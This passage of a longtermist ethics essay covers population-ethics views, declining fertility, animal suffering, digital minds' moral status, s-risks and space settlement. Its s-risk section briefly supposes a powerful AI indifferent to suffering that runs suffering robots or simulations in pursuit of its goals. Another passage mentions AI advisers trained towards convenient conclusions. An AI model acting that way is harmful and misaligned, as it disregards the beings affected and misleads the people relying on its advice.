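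Dickens considers a case in which extinction, a permanent stay on Earth and settlement of the galaxy each have a one-in-three chance, and settling the galaxy is worth a trillion times as much as staying. He concludes that ruling out the stay on Earth would be a trillion times better than ruling out extinction. This assumes, as he says in a footnote, that humanity will stay on Earth if it avoids extinction. If the survivors instead had an even chance of settling the galaxy, ruling out extinction would be about half as good as ruling out the stay on Earth. Anyone who thinks survivors would probably spread out therefore has much less reason to worry about smallness as a separate problem.

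### Choosing between numbers and happiness

Suppose a civilisation could use the same resources to support either 100 billion lives with a welfare of 100 each (World A) or 10 trillion lives with a welfare of 5 each (World B).

| View | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $10^{13}$ | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | B |
| Critical level of 10 | $9 \times 10^{12}$ | $-5 \times 10^{13}$ | A |
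| Average | 100 | 5 | A |

On the total view, choosing A loses four-fifths of the achievable value. With a critical level of 10, choosing B is worse than leaving the universe empty, because each of the 10 trillion people subtracts 5 from the total. The two worlds tie at a critical level of about 4, and above that A is better. A small disagreement about how good a life must be before it improves the world can therefore reverse the choice.

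Splitting the resources does not solve the problem, because no population size is safe on every view. Half of A and half of B would together have a total welfare of $3 \times 10^{13}$, or 60% of B's, which is a respectable result on the total view. With a critical level of 10, though, the mixture is worth about $-2 \times 10^{13}$, still far worse than nothing.

The length of lives also complicates the comparison. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future might contain a few extraordinarily long-lived beings, or mostly very short-lived ones, such as digital minds run for a single task and then shut down. On the total view, if each extra year adds less value to a life than the year before, a world with a few very long lives loses most of its possible value. On a critical-level view, a world of happy but very brief lives might have negative value, because none lasts long enough to reach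 the critical level.

The choice between A and B arises because resources are fixed. A civilisation that settles more planets gets more resources, so it may be able to grow without making anyone worse off. Consider a third world with 10 trillion people at a welfare of 100. It is a hundred times as good as A on the total view, with or without a critical level of 10, and equally good on the average view. Defenders of the naively extrapolated future therefore can't just say that a few happy people are better than many with mediocre lives. They need a reason to think that extra people with excellent lives add little or nothing.

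### Objections to counting the missing people

Person-affecting theorists have a reason not to regret an empty galaxy, since it leaves nobody worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in the 1970s by saying that he favoured making people happy but was neutral about making happy people. On a milder view, creating happy people is good but matters much less than relieving misery. Someone who holds this view could regard a small civilisation without poverty as a triumph and the empty galaxy as a minor disappointment.

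Bostrom argues that even a person-affecting theorist might want to settle space, for the sake of people who are already alive. If medicine could halt ageing, some of them might live to use the resources of other star systems, perhaps for billions of subjective years and with much greater mental powers. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. But the argument works only if extra resources keep improving a single life almost without limit, and he admits that wealth does little for people today once they have met their basic needs. A person-affecting theorist who accepts this argument would also want to develop technology sooner than a total utilitarian would, since people alive today gain nothing from settlement that happens after they die.

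Other critics attack the total view directly. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the repugnant conclusion. For example, one world might have ten billion people with superb lives, at a welfare of 100 each, and another might have 200 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01 each. Total welfare is $10^{12}$ in the first world and $2 \times 10^{12}$ in the second, so on the total view the second is better. Parfit found this very hard to believe, and many philosophers regard it as a decisive objection.

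The rival views have unwelcome implications too. With a critical level of 10, adding a thousand people at a welfare of 5 lowers the world's value by 5,000, while adding one person in torment at minus 1,000 lowers it by 1,010, so creating the tormented person would be better on this view. On the average view, adding people with a welfare of 90 to World A makes it worse, although they have wonderful lives and harm nobody. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy all of several conditions that most people find compelling.

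The repugnant conclusion is a good reason to hesitate before accepting less happy lives in exchange for a larger population. It is a much weaker objection to a large population of very happy people, which is all the argument from scale requires. A critic could still reject the total view because of Parfit's case, but would then have to say which alternative they accept and what it implies about the third world, with its 10 trillion excellent lives.

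Another objection is that the argument treats people as containers of value. The philosopher Tom Regan compared utilitarianism to caring about cups only for the liquid in them. Bostrom's wording is open to this objection, since he describes people as a kind of "value-structure" that a civilisation could make out of starlight. Parents who love a child care about the child's welfare because they care about the child. If people's welfare matters because the people themselves matter, humanity fails nobody by leaving a galaxy empty.

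The charge is strongest in cases of replacement. Taken alone, the total view implies that painlessly killing someone and creating a new person makes the world no worse, as long as the new person's welfare makes up for everything the victim loses. Most people think this leaves out something important about the victim. But one can value each person for their own sake and still think it good that more people get to exist. The objection is a strong reason to reject the total view as a complete account of ethics, but a weaker reason to think that a civilisation's size doesn't matter.

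### Falling birth rates

Dickens assumed in 2020 that the population would settle at around ten billion. The UN's 2024 projections instead show it peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and slipping to 10.2 billion by 2100, as IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and it takes about 2.1 to keep a population steady. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

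World population could peak sooner. Pielke's *Take the Under* (The Honest Broker, 2024) discusses evidence that forecasters keep overestimating births. For example, the UN expected about 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. The article also cites the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whose calculations suggest a peak of around 9 billion people in 2054.

Few population projections go beyond 2100, but IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a study by Samir KC that extends to 2300. In its central scenario, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The range is wide because small differences in family size compound over generations. The central scenario assumes that women eventually have an average of 1.75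 children each, which makes each generation about a sixth smaller than the last. At that rate, a population halves roughly every four generations.

Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that researchers who care about the long-term future have paid too little attention to this possibility. They project only 30 billion future humans, according to *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"*, a forum post about their work. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a civilisation that stays on Earth is about 3,000 times larger. The smaller future could come about without a catastrophe, through billions of couples choosing to have one or two children.

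Such projections depend on people's wishes staying much the same for centuries. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a summary of the argument, Geruso writes that people worldwide will most likely choose to have too few children to replace themselves. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso's later book dismisses the idea that later generations might want different things. His complaint is fair, since nobody has evidence about what people will want in 2300. *Long-term population projections* (2024) allows for this uncertainty by including scenarios in which fertility recovers as well as ones in which it stays low.

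On the total view, a temporary population decline would do very little harm. A population growing by 1% a year doubles every 70 years, so it could recover from 1 billion to 10 billion in less than 250 years, and Bostrom's figures imply that delays of this length hardly matter. A decline is dangerous on this view if it never ends, or if it leaves too few people to develop the technology for leaving Earth. Geruso and Spears expect a shrinking population to make slower technological progress and to have more trouble paying for very large projects.

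Many people would welcome a smaller population. The Austin Chronicle reports that most respondents to a 2023 UN survey said the world already had too many people. Voters who feel this way are unlikely to ask their governments to fill other planets.

### Reasons to stay on Earth

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people will ever spread across the galaxy. In the interview *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), he says that other star systems are extremely far away, the journey would be hard on the body, messages home would take years, and settlers would have to build an atmosphere when they arrived. He sees some value in spreading humanity out as insurance against disaster, but he thinks people could do that under the ocean or in remote parts of the Earth.

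Past migrations partly support his doubts. People usually moved to find land or work, often when their numbers were growing. A shrinking population needs less land, and the land on other planets is worse than in Antarctica, where hardly anyone wants to live. Settling another star system might also require an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and there may never be a war or rivalry that makes it seem worthwhile.

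Greaves and MacAskill reply that scientists know of no obstacle that would make space settlement impossible. They add that digital beings could survive a long voyage much more easily than humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider widespread settlement likely if humanity survives, and think it could begin within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth.

Cowen's argument about distance is also weaker for the Solar System, where a message takes hours at most to reach any of the planets. A civilisation that never left the Solar System could still collect more than two billion times as much sunlight as humanity can now. In Greaves and MacAskill's table, expanding from Earth to the Solar System multiplies the number of biological lives by $10^{13}$, and expanding from there to the Milky Way multiplies it by another $10^9$.

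Cowen may be right about what most people will want, but space settlement doesn't require most people to go. If it became cheap enough for a religious sect or a rich eccentric to pay for, a single willing group in a million years might be enough to start it. If it always took the resources of a whole civilisation, a lack of public interest could keep everyone at home. Governments might also forbid settlement, but to prevent it, a ban would have to hold everywhere for as long as anyone could break it.

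People might have moral reasons to ban the settlement of other star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmentalist views, and views that prioritise preventing suffering, imply that settlement could be a catastrophe however people divided up the star systems. On these views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve. For someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than the barren rock it replaces, the preserve would waste almost all of the future's potential value.

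If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation with 20 billion galaxies available would lose only one part in 20 billion of the possible value by leaving the entire Milky Way untouched. Leaving half of the galaxies untouched would lose half the value, which would put the future right at the threshold for being mostly great. Some conservationists might be delighted with a compromise that left ten billion galaxies untouched, but others think that settlement is wrong wherever it happens, and they would see settling the other ten billion as destruction on an unimaginable scale.

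## Animals and digital beings whose interests are not counted

Whether or not people settle other planets, they will act on moral beliefs that could be badly mistaken. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal societies today are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe only if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), large in scale, and the shared responsibility of many members of society. For example, Americans who owned no slaves shared responsibility for slavery by buying what slaves produced.

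People can take part in such a wrong with a clear conscience. Williams supposes that some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition. He thinks that their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but that their lives were still moral failures.

### Two arguments for an undiscovered wrong

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners, and most of these societies thought their values were sound. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks the first generation to get everything right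 is more likely to have parents who got nearly everything right.

The argument questions present standards while relying on them to judge that the Romans were wrong, but this does little to weaken it. If present standards are badly wrong, we are already making serious mistakes, and if they are roughly right, hundreds of societies made serious mistakes while feeling as confident as we do.

A better objection is that modern democracies, unlike Rome, let the people they mistreat publish, organise and often vote. These freedoms helped to end segregation and to win women the vote, and they should make some kinds of catastrophe rarer now. But they don't protect victims who cannot speak for themselves, so the remaining mistakes are more likely to involve such victims.

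The second argument is disjunctive, meaning that it adds up many separate ways of being wrong. A society might be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how to punish crime, how to share wealth, or what it owes to strangers and future generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident that a given practice is not catastrophically wrong, and equally confident about 14 others. If the 15 judgements are independent, the person's confidence that all of them are correct should be

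$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

It is then more likely than not that at least one practice is a catastrophe.

Williams considers this estimate conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. A country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the 5% chances would add up to a 75% chance of making one of them. But mistakes can also go together, which makes it more likely that there are none. If the 15 practices fell into three groups, and everything in a group depended on one underlying question, such as whether animals matter, there would be only three independent chances of error, and confidence that all is well would rise to 86%. Being 99% confident about each of 15 independent practices would also give 86%. The 46% is therefore only an illustration, but Williams is right that being fairly sure of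 each practice doesn't justify being sure of them all.

No policy can rule out every possible moral mistake, because avoiding many of them means risking others. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If moral worth depends on consciousness and a pig has a hundredth as much consciousness as a person, killing a hundred million pigs a year is about as bad. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, about a million American women a year may be accepting life-changing burdens because their culture has misled them about accidental pregnancies.

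There may also be wrongs that almost nobody has considered. Williams gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. It might allow a conscious mind in one half to give orders to a second mind in the other. In the worst case, 300 million Americans would each have a bored and frustrated slave in their head. Since people can't take precautions against a mistake they haven't thought of, Williams recommends faster intellectual progress, savings to pay for reforms, and laws that expire unless renewed.

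His threshold for a catastrophe is roughly a million victims a year, or about 0.01% of the people alive today. On the total view, a future with a wrong that size could still be mostly great. A hidden wrong would usually have to affect a large share of all beings to remove most of the future's value, although some views give enormous weight to even a small share of suffering.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with very different moral outlooks already think the world is gravely flawed. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans, who give equal weight to people in every country, point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Environmentalists see mass extinction, many socialists see inequality and alienated workers, and many religious people think most of humanity follows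 the wrong faith.

These complaints cannot all be right, and remedies for some would make others worse. Raising birth rates, as some conservatives want, would alarm environmentalists who want fewer people. The range of complaints is therefore weak evidence for any particular mistake. But it does suggest that few moral outlooks treat wealth and freedom as enough for a good world, so a richer and freer future might also disappoint most of them.

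### Farmed animals

Farmed animals are the largest group today whose interests may not be counted. The figures below for land animals come from *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a compilation of United Nations data by the advocacy research group Faunalytics. Governments report fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) does this for farmed fish, and *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) does it for wild-caught fish. The figures for shrimp and insects come from *Factory farming*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

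| Animals | Number killed each year |
|---|---|
| Farmed land animals (2024) | 88 billion |
| Farmed fish (2019) | 78–171 billion |
| Wild-caught fish (average, 2000–2019) | 1.1–2.2 trillion |
| Farmed shrimp | 210–530 billion |
| Farmed crickets, mealworms and black soldier flies | 850 billion–1.04 trillion |

Most farmed land animals are chickens. According to 80,000 Hours, breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that some reach slaughter weight in five weeks, and many have trouble walking or breathing. A caged laying hen typically has about 0.07 square metres of space, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. 80,000 Hours estimates that 97.5% of farmed animals live in factory farms, though it says the term has no clear definition.

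It is extremely uncertain how much the suffering of farmed animals matters compared with human suffering. 80,000 Hours estimates that farming kills 1.6 to 4.5 trillion animals a year, including those that die before slaughter, and that the suffering involved in slaughter alone is equivalent to between 60 million and 800 billion people going through the same thing. The second range is so wide because nobody knows how much a shrimp or a cricket can feel, or whether it can feel anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

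Growing wealth has not solved the problem so far. The number of land animals slaughtered rose by 1.85% in 2024, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Mood and colleagues found that the number of farmed fish killed each year had grown ninefold since 1990.

Ignorance explains only part of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 2018 survey in which 62–79% of people in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that food animals feel pain about as much as humans do. Cruelty to animals is a felony in every US state, but these laws typically exempt farm animals. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* reports that most people in surveys worldwide find common farming practices unacceptable, even in countries that eat a lot of meat. Dickens points to a 2015 Gallup poll in which 32% of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, although only about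 5% were vegetarian. Some respondents probably gave the answer they thought sounded best, but the gap between stated views and diets is still striking.

Factory farming may not last, because few people will have a reason to keep chickens in sheds if companies learn to make better and cheaper meat without animals. 80,000 Hours guesses that work against factory farming today has little effect on the very long-run future. But indifference to animals' interests could do lasting damage if it extends to beings that future societies create in much larger numbers.

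### Wild animals on other planets

Wild animals greatly outnumber humans, especially if one counts insects and tiny worms. Many species produce far more young than can survive. If each female in a stable frog population lays 2,000 eggs in her lifetime, an average of two offspring survive to replace their parents, and the other 1,998 die young, often from hunger, disease or predators. If tadpoles can suffer, such a population might contain more misery than happiness even if the adults live well.

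Settlers could spread these conditions without meaning any harm. Most people value nature, and many would want forests and wildlife on a new planet. Making a barren planet habitable might also require a working ecosystem, including insects. If settlers copied Earth's ecosystems on a million planets, they would multiply wild animal suffering about a million times. Dickens thinks a galaxy full of humans and wild animals could be worse than extinction.

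Spreading miserable animals across space is bad on more moral views than staying on Earth is. Even people who are neutral about creating happy beings usually think it wrong to create miserable ones. On some person-affecting views, the happiness of new settlers could not make up for any of the animals' misery.

Space settlers might not spread wild animal suffering. Nobody knows whether most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, or whether insects have experiences. The human population has grown much faster than most wild populations over the past century, so settlers might bring few animals with them. They might also live in computers and need no ecosystems, or use advanced technology to prevent disease and starvation among wild animals.

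Those last two possibilities depend on what people want. Some might prefer to keep their bodies and their forests. Others might see a reserve without predators as artificial and resist attempts to create one. People who want to protect other planets from human interference and people who worry about the welfare of wild animals could at least agree to leave lifeless planets lifeless, though some conservationists might prefer to bring life to them.

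### Whether moral concern keeps expanding

A more hopeful view is that people will gradually come to care about all these beings. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that humans evolved to care about relatives and people who return favours, but that reasoning leads them to care about others too. Someone who has to justify their conduct to others must give reasons that an outsider could accept, so they can't just say that their own interests matter more because they are theirs. Singer thinks this process extends concern from the family to the tribe, the nation, all of humanity and finally every creature that can suffer.

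Dickens suspects that trade explains more of the history. Over the past few centuries, most people became better off because they could gain by helping each other, for example by inventing something and selling it. Animals and future people have nothing to sell, and any benefits they got from economic growth were mostly unintended. He tentatively thinks that powerful groups mostly extended concern to outsiders when they could trade with those outsiders or their relatives. He says that slavery ended in the developed world only after industrialisation had made it largely unprofitable.

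Slavery is a poor example of Williams's point. He accepts that slaveholders in the American South were right to expect abolition to damage their economy, and several states left the Union because they feared it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual budget. British taxpayers gained little from this, and many had campaigned for abolition on moral grounds.

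Enslaved people also always had something valuable to offer, but their owners had no need to trade for their labour because they could take it by force. A more convincing version of Dickens's explanation is that groups gain protection when they become able to refuse, leave, fight or vote. Animals cannot do most of these things, so this version is no more hopeful for them.

Laws on animal cruelty partly support both sides. A stray dog has nothing to offer in return for legal protection, so people who support protecting it must be acting from sympathy, as Singer would expect. But protecting stray dogs costs most people almost nothing, whereas protecting chickens would raise the price of food, and the law usually doesn't protect them. Concern for some beings has also shrunk. Many earlier societies gave great weight to the wishes of dead ancestors or to sacred animals, but few modern ones do.

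If Singer is right, a civilisation with plenty of time for reflection should eventually count the interests of every being that can suffer. To do so, on Dickens's account, it would have to behave very differently from past societies. On either account, a rich civilisation could help other beings once doing so took few enough resources, but someone would still have to recognise that those beings have interests.

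### Digital beings as property

Digital beings are minds that run on computers and may have interests that matter morally. Nobody has shown that any exist yet. If they come to exist, they may vastly outnumber biological beings, because a computer can copy a program in seconds. A mistake in how they are treated could then affect most minds in the universe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill first consider a future in which the law treats digital beings as it treats software now, so that people own them and can do what they like with them. The beings might suffer. Even if they did not, their lives might be much worse than they could have been, which would be an enormous loss if digital beings made up most of the population. Switching off a digital being or changing it drastically might count as death, which might be bad in itself. Owning a being with moral status, meaning one whose interests count for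 its own sake, might also be wrong even if it enjoyed its life and work.

An owner could avoid complaints by designing workers that want nothing more than to work. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* argues that it could be permissible to create intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. He wrote it in the 2000s, when the few philosophers who had discussed robot servitude mostly regarded it as a new form of slavery. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

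Slavery usually forces people to give up plans they already have. A designed servant has no earlier plans, and if its makers had given it different desires, they would arguably have created someone else, so it is hard to say that they made this particular servant worse off. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it harms someone.

But the same defence would excuse some of what Huxley's hatcheries do, since an Epsilon who wants only simple work has no earlier ambitions to give up. Someone who objects to the hatcheries because the state shapes people for its own convenience should probably object to designed servants too. Parents also shape what their children want, but they can't fix a child's ambitions in advance, and most children eventually reject some of what they learned. A digital servant that could examine its desires and change its mind would be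 in a better position than one whose makers had removed that ability.

Digital servants' own testimony would be weak evidence of what they feel, because a company that trains a system to be helpful could also train it to express satisfaction or to deny having feelings, whether or not either was true. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people may also rely on AI advisers whose training biases them towards convenient conclusions, such as that digital beings are mere tools.

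### Digital beings as citizens

Giving digital beings full rights could also go badly wrong. Suppose a million digital citizens each have a vote and their number doubles every month. After 13 months, there would be more than eight billion, about as many as there are humans. A month later, they would have roughly two-thirds of the votes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if human values are distinctively important, a future these voters controlled might lose almost everything worthwhile. But if the digital majority had better values than humans do, its control could be an improvement.

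Ordinary democratic rules were designed for a world where nobody can create a million adult voters in an afternoon. A society could make all copies of one mind share a single vote, but copies that had lived apart for years might have very different views. It could limit copying, but this would restrict some beings' freedom to reproduce. It could also give digital beings a fixed share of seats in parliament, but each digital citizen would lose influence as the digital population grew.

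*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines a further difficulty, that some digital minds might have much stronger claims to resources than any human. They might gain more wellbeing from the same amount of energy, for example by thinking so fast that they fit hundreds of years of experience into a short time. Shulman and Bostrom call such minds super-beneficiaries. They resemble Nozick's (1974) "utility monster", a being that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

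*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* on the EA Forum adds that digital minds could quickly outnumber humans and cause enormous economic growth. A companion post by the same writer, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind with a very strong claim and a large group with ordinary claims. The two define a super-beneficiary as an individual but list rapid reproduction as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries.

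On the total view, a mind with a thousand times the wellbeing of a human counts the same as a thousand minds with human levels of wellbeing, but other views can treat the two cases differently. Someone who believes in equal rights may think that the single mind deserves one vote and an ordinary share of resources, while the thousand minds deserve a thousand votes and a thousand shares. An egalitarian might give the single mind a smaller share, since it is already so well off.

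Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could satisfy almost everyone. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, the result would be about 99.99% as good on the total view as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might still be very rich, since 0.01% of the Sun's output alone is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The compromise depends on the super-beneficiaries keeping their word after they no longer need human cooperation. It also offers little to people who think humans should remain in charge, even if humans would be a rich minority.

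### Law, company policy and opinion in 2025 and 2026

Some lawmakers have moved to rule out rights before anyone knows whether they are needed. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, non-human animals, environmental features and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. In 2025, an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

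Legal personhood is separate from moral status. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing. The law protects dogs from cruelty without making them legal persons, so Idaho could ban cruelty to digital beings without changing its personhood law. The Ohio bill would go further by declaring all AI systems non-sentient, although whether a system is sentient depends on facts about that system. Legislators can repeal such statutes, but repeal becomes harder if whole industries come to depend on them.

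AI developers disagree about how to respond to the possibility that AI systems have welfare. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. That November, it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour) for at least as long as the company exists. These measures cost Anthropic little, and neither limits how much work its customers can give the models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people might campaign for those systems' rights.

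The public is more open to the idea than these laws suggest. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 20% of American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%.

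More respondents supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment. This is discouraging, since widespread sympathy for animals has done little for most chickens. Respondents to surveys like these are also judging systems they can only imagine. They might become more sympathetic after years of friendly conversation with an AI, or less sympathetic if they had to pay more for its services.

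### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, in an amount that is significant relative to all expected future suffering. An s-risk need not involve an existential catastrophe. Suppose a future has $10^{35}$ happy beings and some event adds $10^{25}$ miserable ones. Only one being in ten billion would be miserable, so on many views the future would still be excellent. But there would be about a quadrillion times as many miserable beings as there are humans alive today.

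This suffering could occur without anyone wanting it. Factory farmers generally want to produce meat cheaply, and the pain of chickens is a side effect that customers don't pay to prevent. Natural selection produced enormous numbers of suffering animals because pain and fear often helped them survive. A large digital economy could repeat either pattern. If its most efficient workers were programs that felt something like distress when they made mistakes, companies might run trillions of them without checking what they felt.

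A powerful AI system with no concern for suffering could cause it in pursuit of almost any goal. It might build robots and factories to collect energy and materials from other star systems. It might also run detailed simulations of ancient Earth for research, with people and animals that had experiences. If some of the robots or simulated beings suffered, the system would have no reason to stop using them as long as they were even slightly useful.

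Suffering could also come from deliberate threats. If one group in a conflict cares about the welfare of others and its rival does not, the rival might threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way. Suffering that arises as a by-product is worrying partly because, unlike this kind of extortion, it doesn't require anyone who is willing to be cruel.

Each of these scenarios is speculative. People who worry about s-risks reply, as Williams does about present-day wrongs, that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. The earlier doubts about his arithmetic apply here too, especially because several of the scenarios depend on the same question of whether simple programs can suffer. An indifferent process might just as easily create happy minds. One response is that suffering may be easier to produce by accident than anything people value highly. Many would think it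 terrible for an isolated mind to spend a few seconds in agony, but would see little point in creating one that felt a few seconds of bliss.

A technologically advanced civilisation may also not need workers that suffer. Machines that feel nothing already do a great deal of work, and engineers might find ways to make programs learn without distress. If this added 1% to the cost of a program, even a mildly compassionate society could afford it. But companies would have to know which programs suffer, and either care enough to pay or be legally required to.

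## Dividing space among its first claimants

The first people to claim other star systems may decide what happens there for billions of years, including how many minds exist and whether any law protects them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think early settlers will claim essentially all the resources humanity can ever have. For these early claims to matter so much, settlers would have to reach distant stars using few resources and then be able to keep them.

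### How quickly settlers could spread

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to send probes to every galaxy humanity can still reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself, along with whatever else its makers want. Nobody has built such a machine, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and a one-gram acorn already grows into an oak that makes more acorns. They settle on a 30-gram replicator, including the AI that runs it, with an upper limit of 500 tonnes, the weight of the replicator in a detailed design from 1980. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also considers replicating probes feasible, and argues that copying errors need not build up over the generations.

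The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Robots would take Mercury apart for material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels would power machines that mine the planet and put new collectors into orbit. These collectors would beam energy back, speeding up the mining. Even if each batch of material took five years to process, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of it dismantled in the last four.

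A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, then fires the probes, so they need to carry fuel only for slowing down on arrival.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
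| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These times apply only if the swarm's whole output goes into the launches. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which is probably one reason their totals are lower than Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy an unshielded probe, so they plan for 40 probes per galaxy. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Milky Way's nearest neighbours. Dust inside the Milky Way might also rule out launching straight from the Sun. Settlers would then have to build bases outside the galaxy before launching, and the six hours would come at the end of a project lasting many thousands of years.

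A heavy replicator would slow expansion less than the table suggests, because nobody has to claim every galaxy at once. At the rate shown for fusion rockets, the swarm could send 500-tonne replicators to a thousand galaxies in under six days. A group that controlled the swarm could therefore gain a great deal from a head start of a few weeks.

Such a group might even claim galaxies that it did not want to use. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a government could send "police probes" everywhere to stop dissidents from escaping, because the expansion of the universe would eventually put a fast enough fugitive beyond anyone's reach. The group might also worry that aliens would take the galaxies and use them against it. The aliens could reason the same way, so each side would have a motive to claim the galaxies first.

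### Whether settlers could keep what they claimed

Strategists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some owners might sell or give systems away, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls such defence dominance plausible, citing distance, the difficulty of aiming, dust clouds, and threats to destroy whatever an attacker hopes to seize.

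Distance protects territory better against capture than against destruction. Invaders have to slow down to land, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, slowing a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed takes a fusion rocket of more than 13 tonnes. Landing 1,000 tonnes of weapons in the same way would mean launching about 450 million tonnes, while the defender could build weapons on the spot with the energy of a whole star. A better way of braking, such as a sail that pushes against a galaxy's magnetic field, would reduce the defender's advantage. An attacker who only wanted to destroy things wouldn't need to brake at all. A one-kilogram object at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

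Aiming is difficult because an attacker ten light years away sees where its targets were ten years ago, and its weapons take at least another ten years to arrive. Defenders could move ships and habitats in the meantime. But they couldn't easily hide a planet, because an attacker can predict its orbit, or a swarm of collectors, because it has to stay near its star.

A defender could also surround the system with dust, and a rough calculation suggests that this would take little material. A shell as wide as Earth's orbit, thick enough to put ten lethal grains in the path of a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre, would weigh only about a ten-millionth as much as Mercury. But this assumes an unshielded probe travelling at 99% of light speed, and a slower or better protected one might get through. The defender would also have to maintain the cloud for as long as anyone might attack.

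Threatening to destroy a star system's resources might deter an attacker who wanted them and believed the threat, but it wouldn't deter one who was happy to see the system ruined. It is also unclear how a defender could ruin a star.

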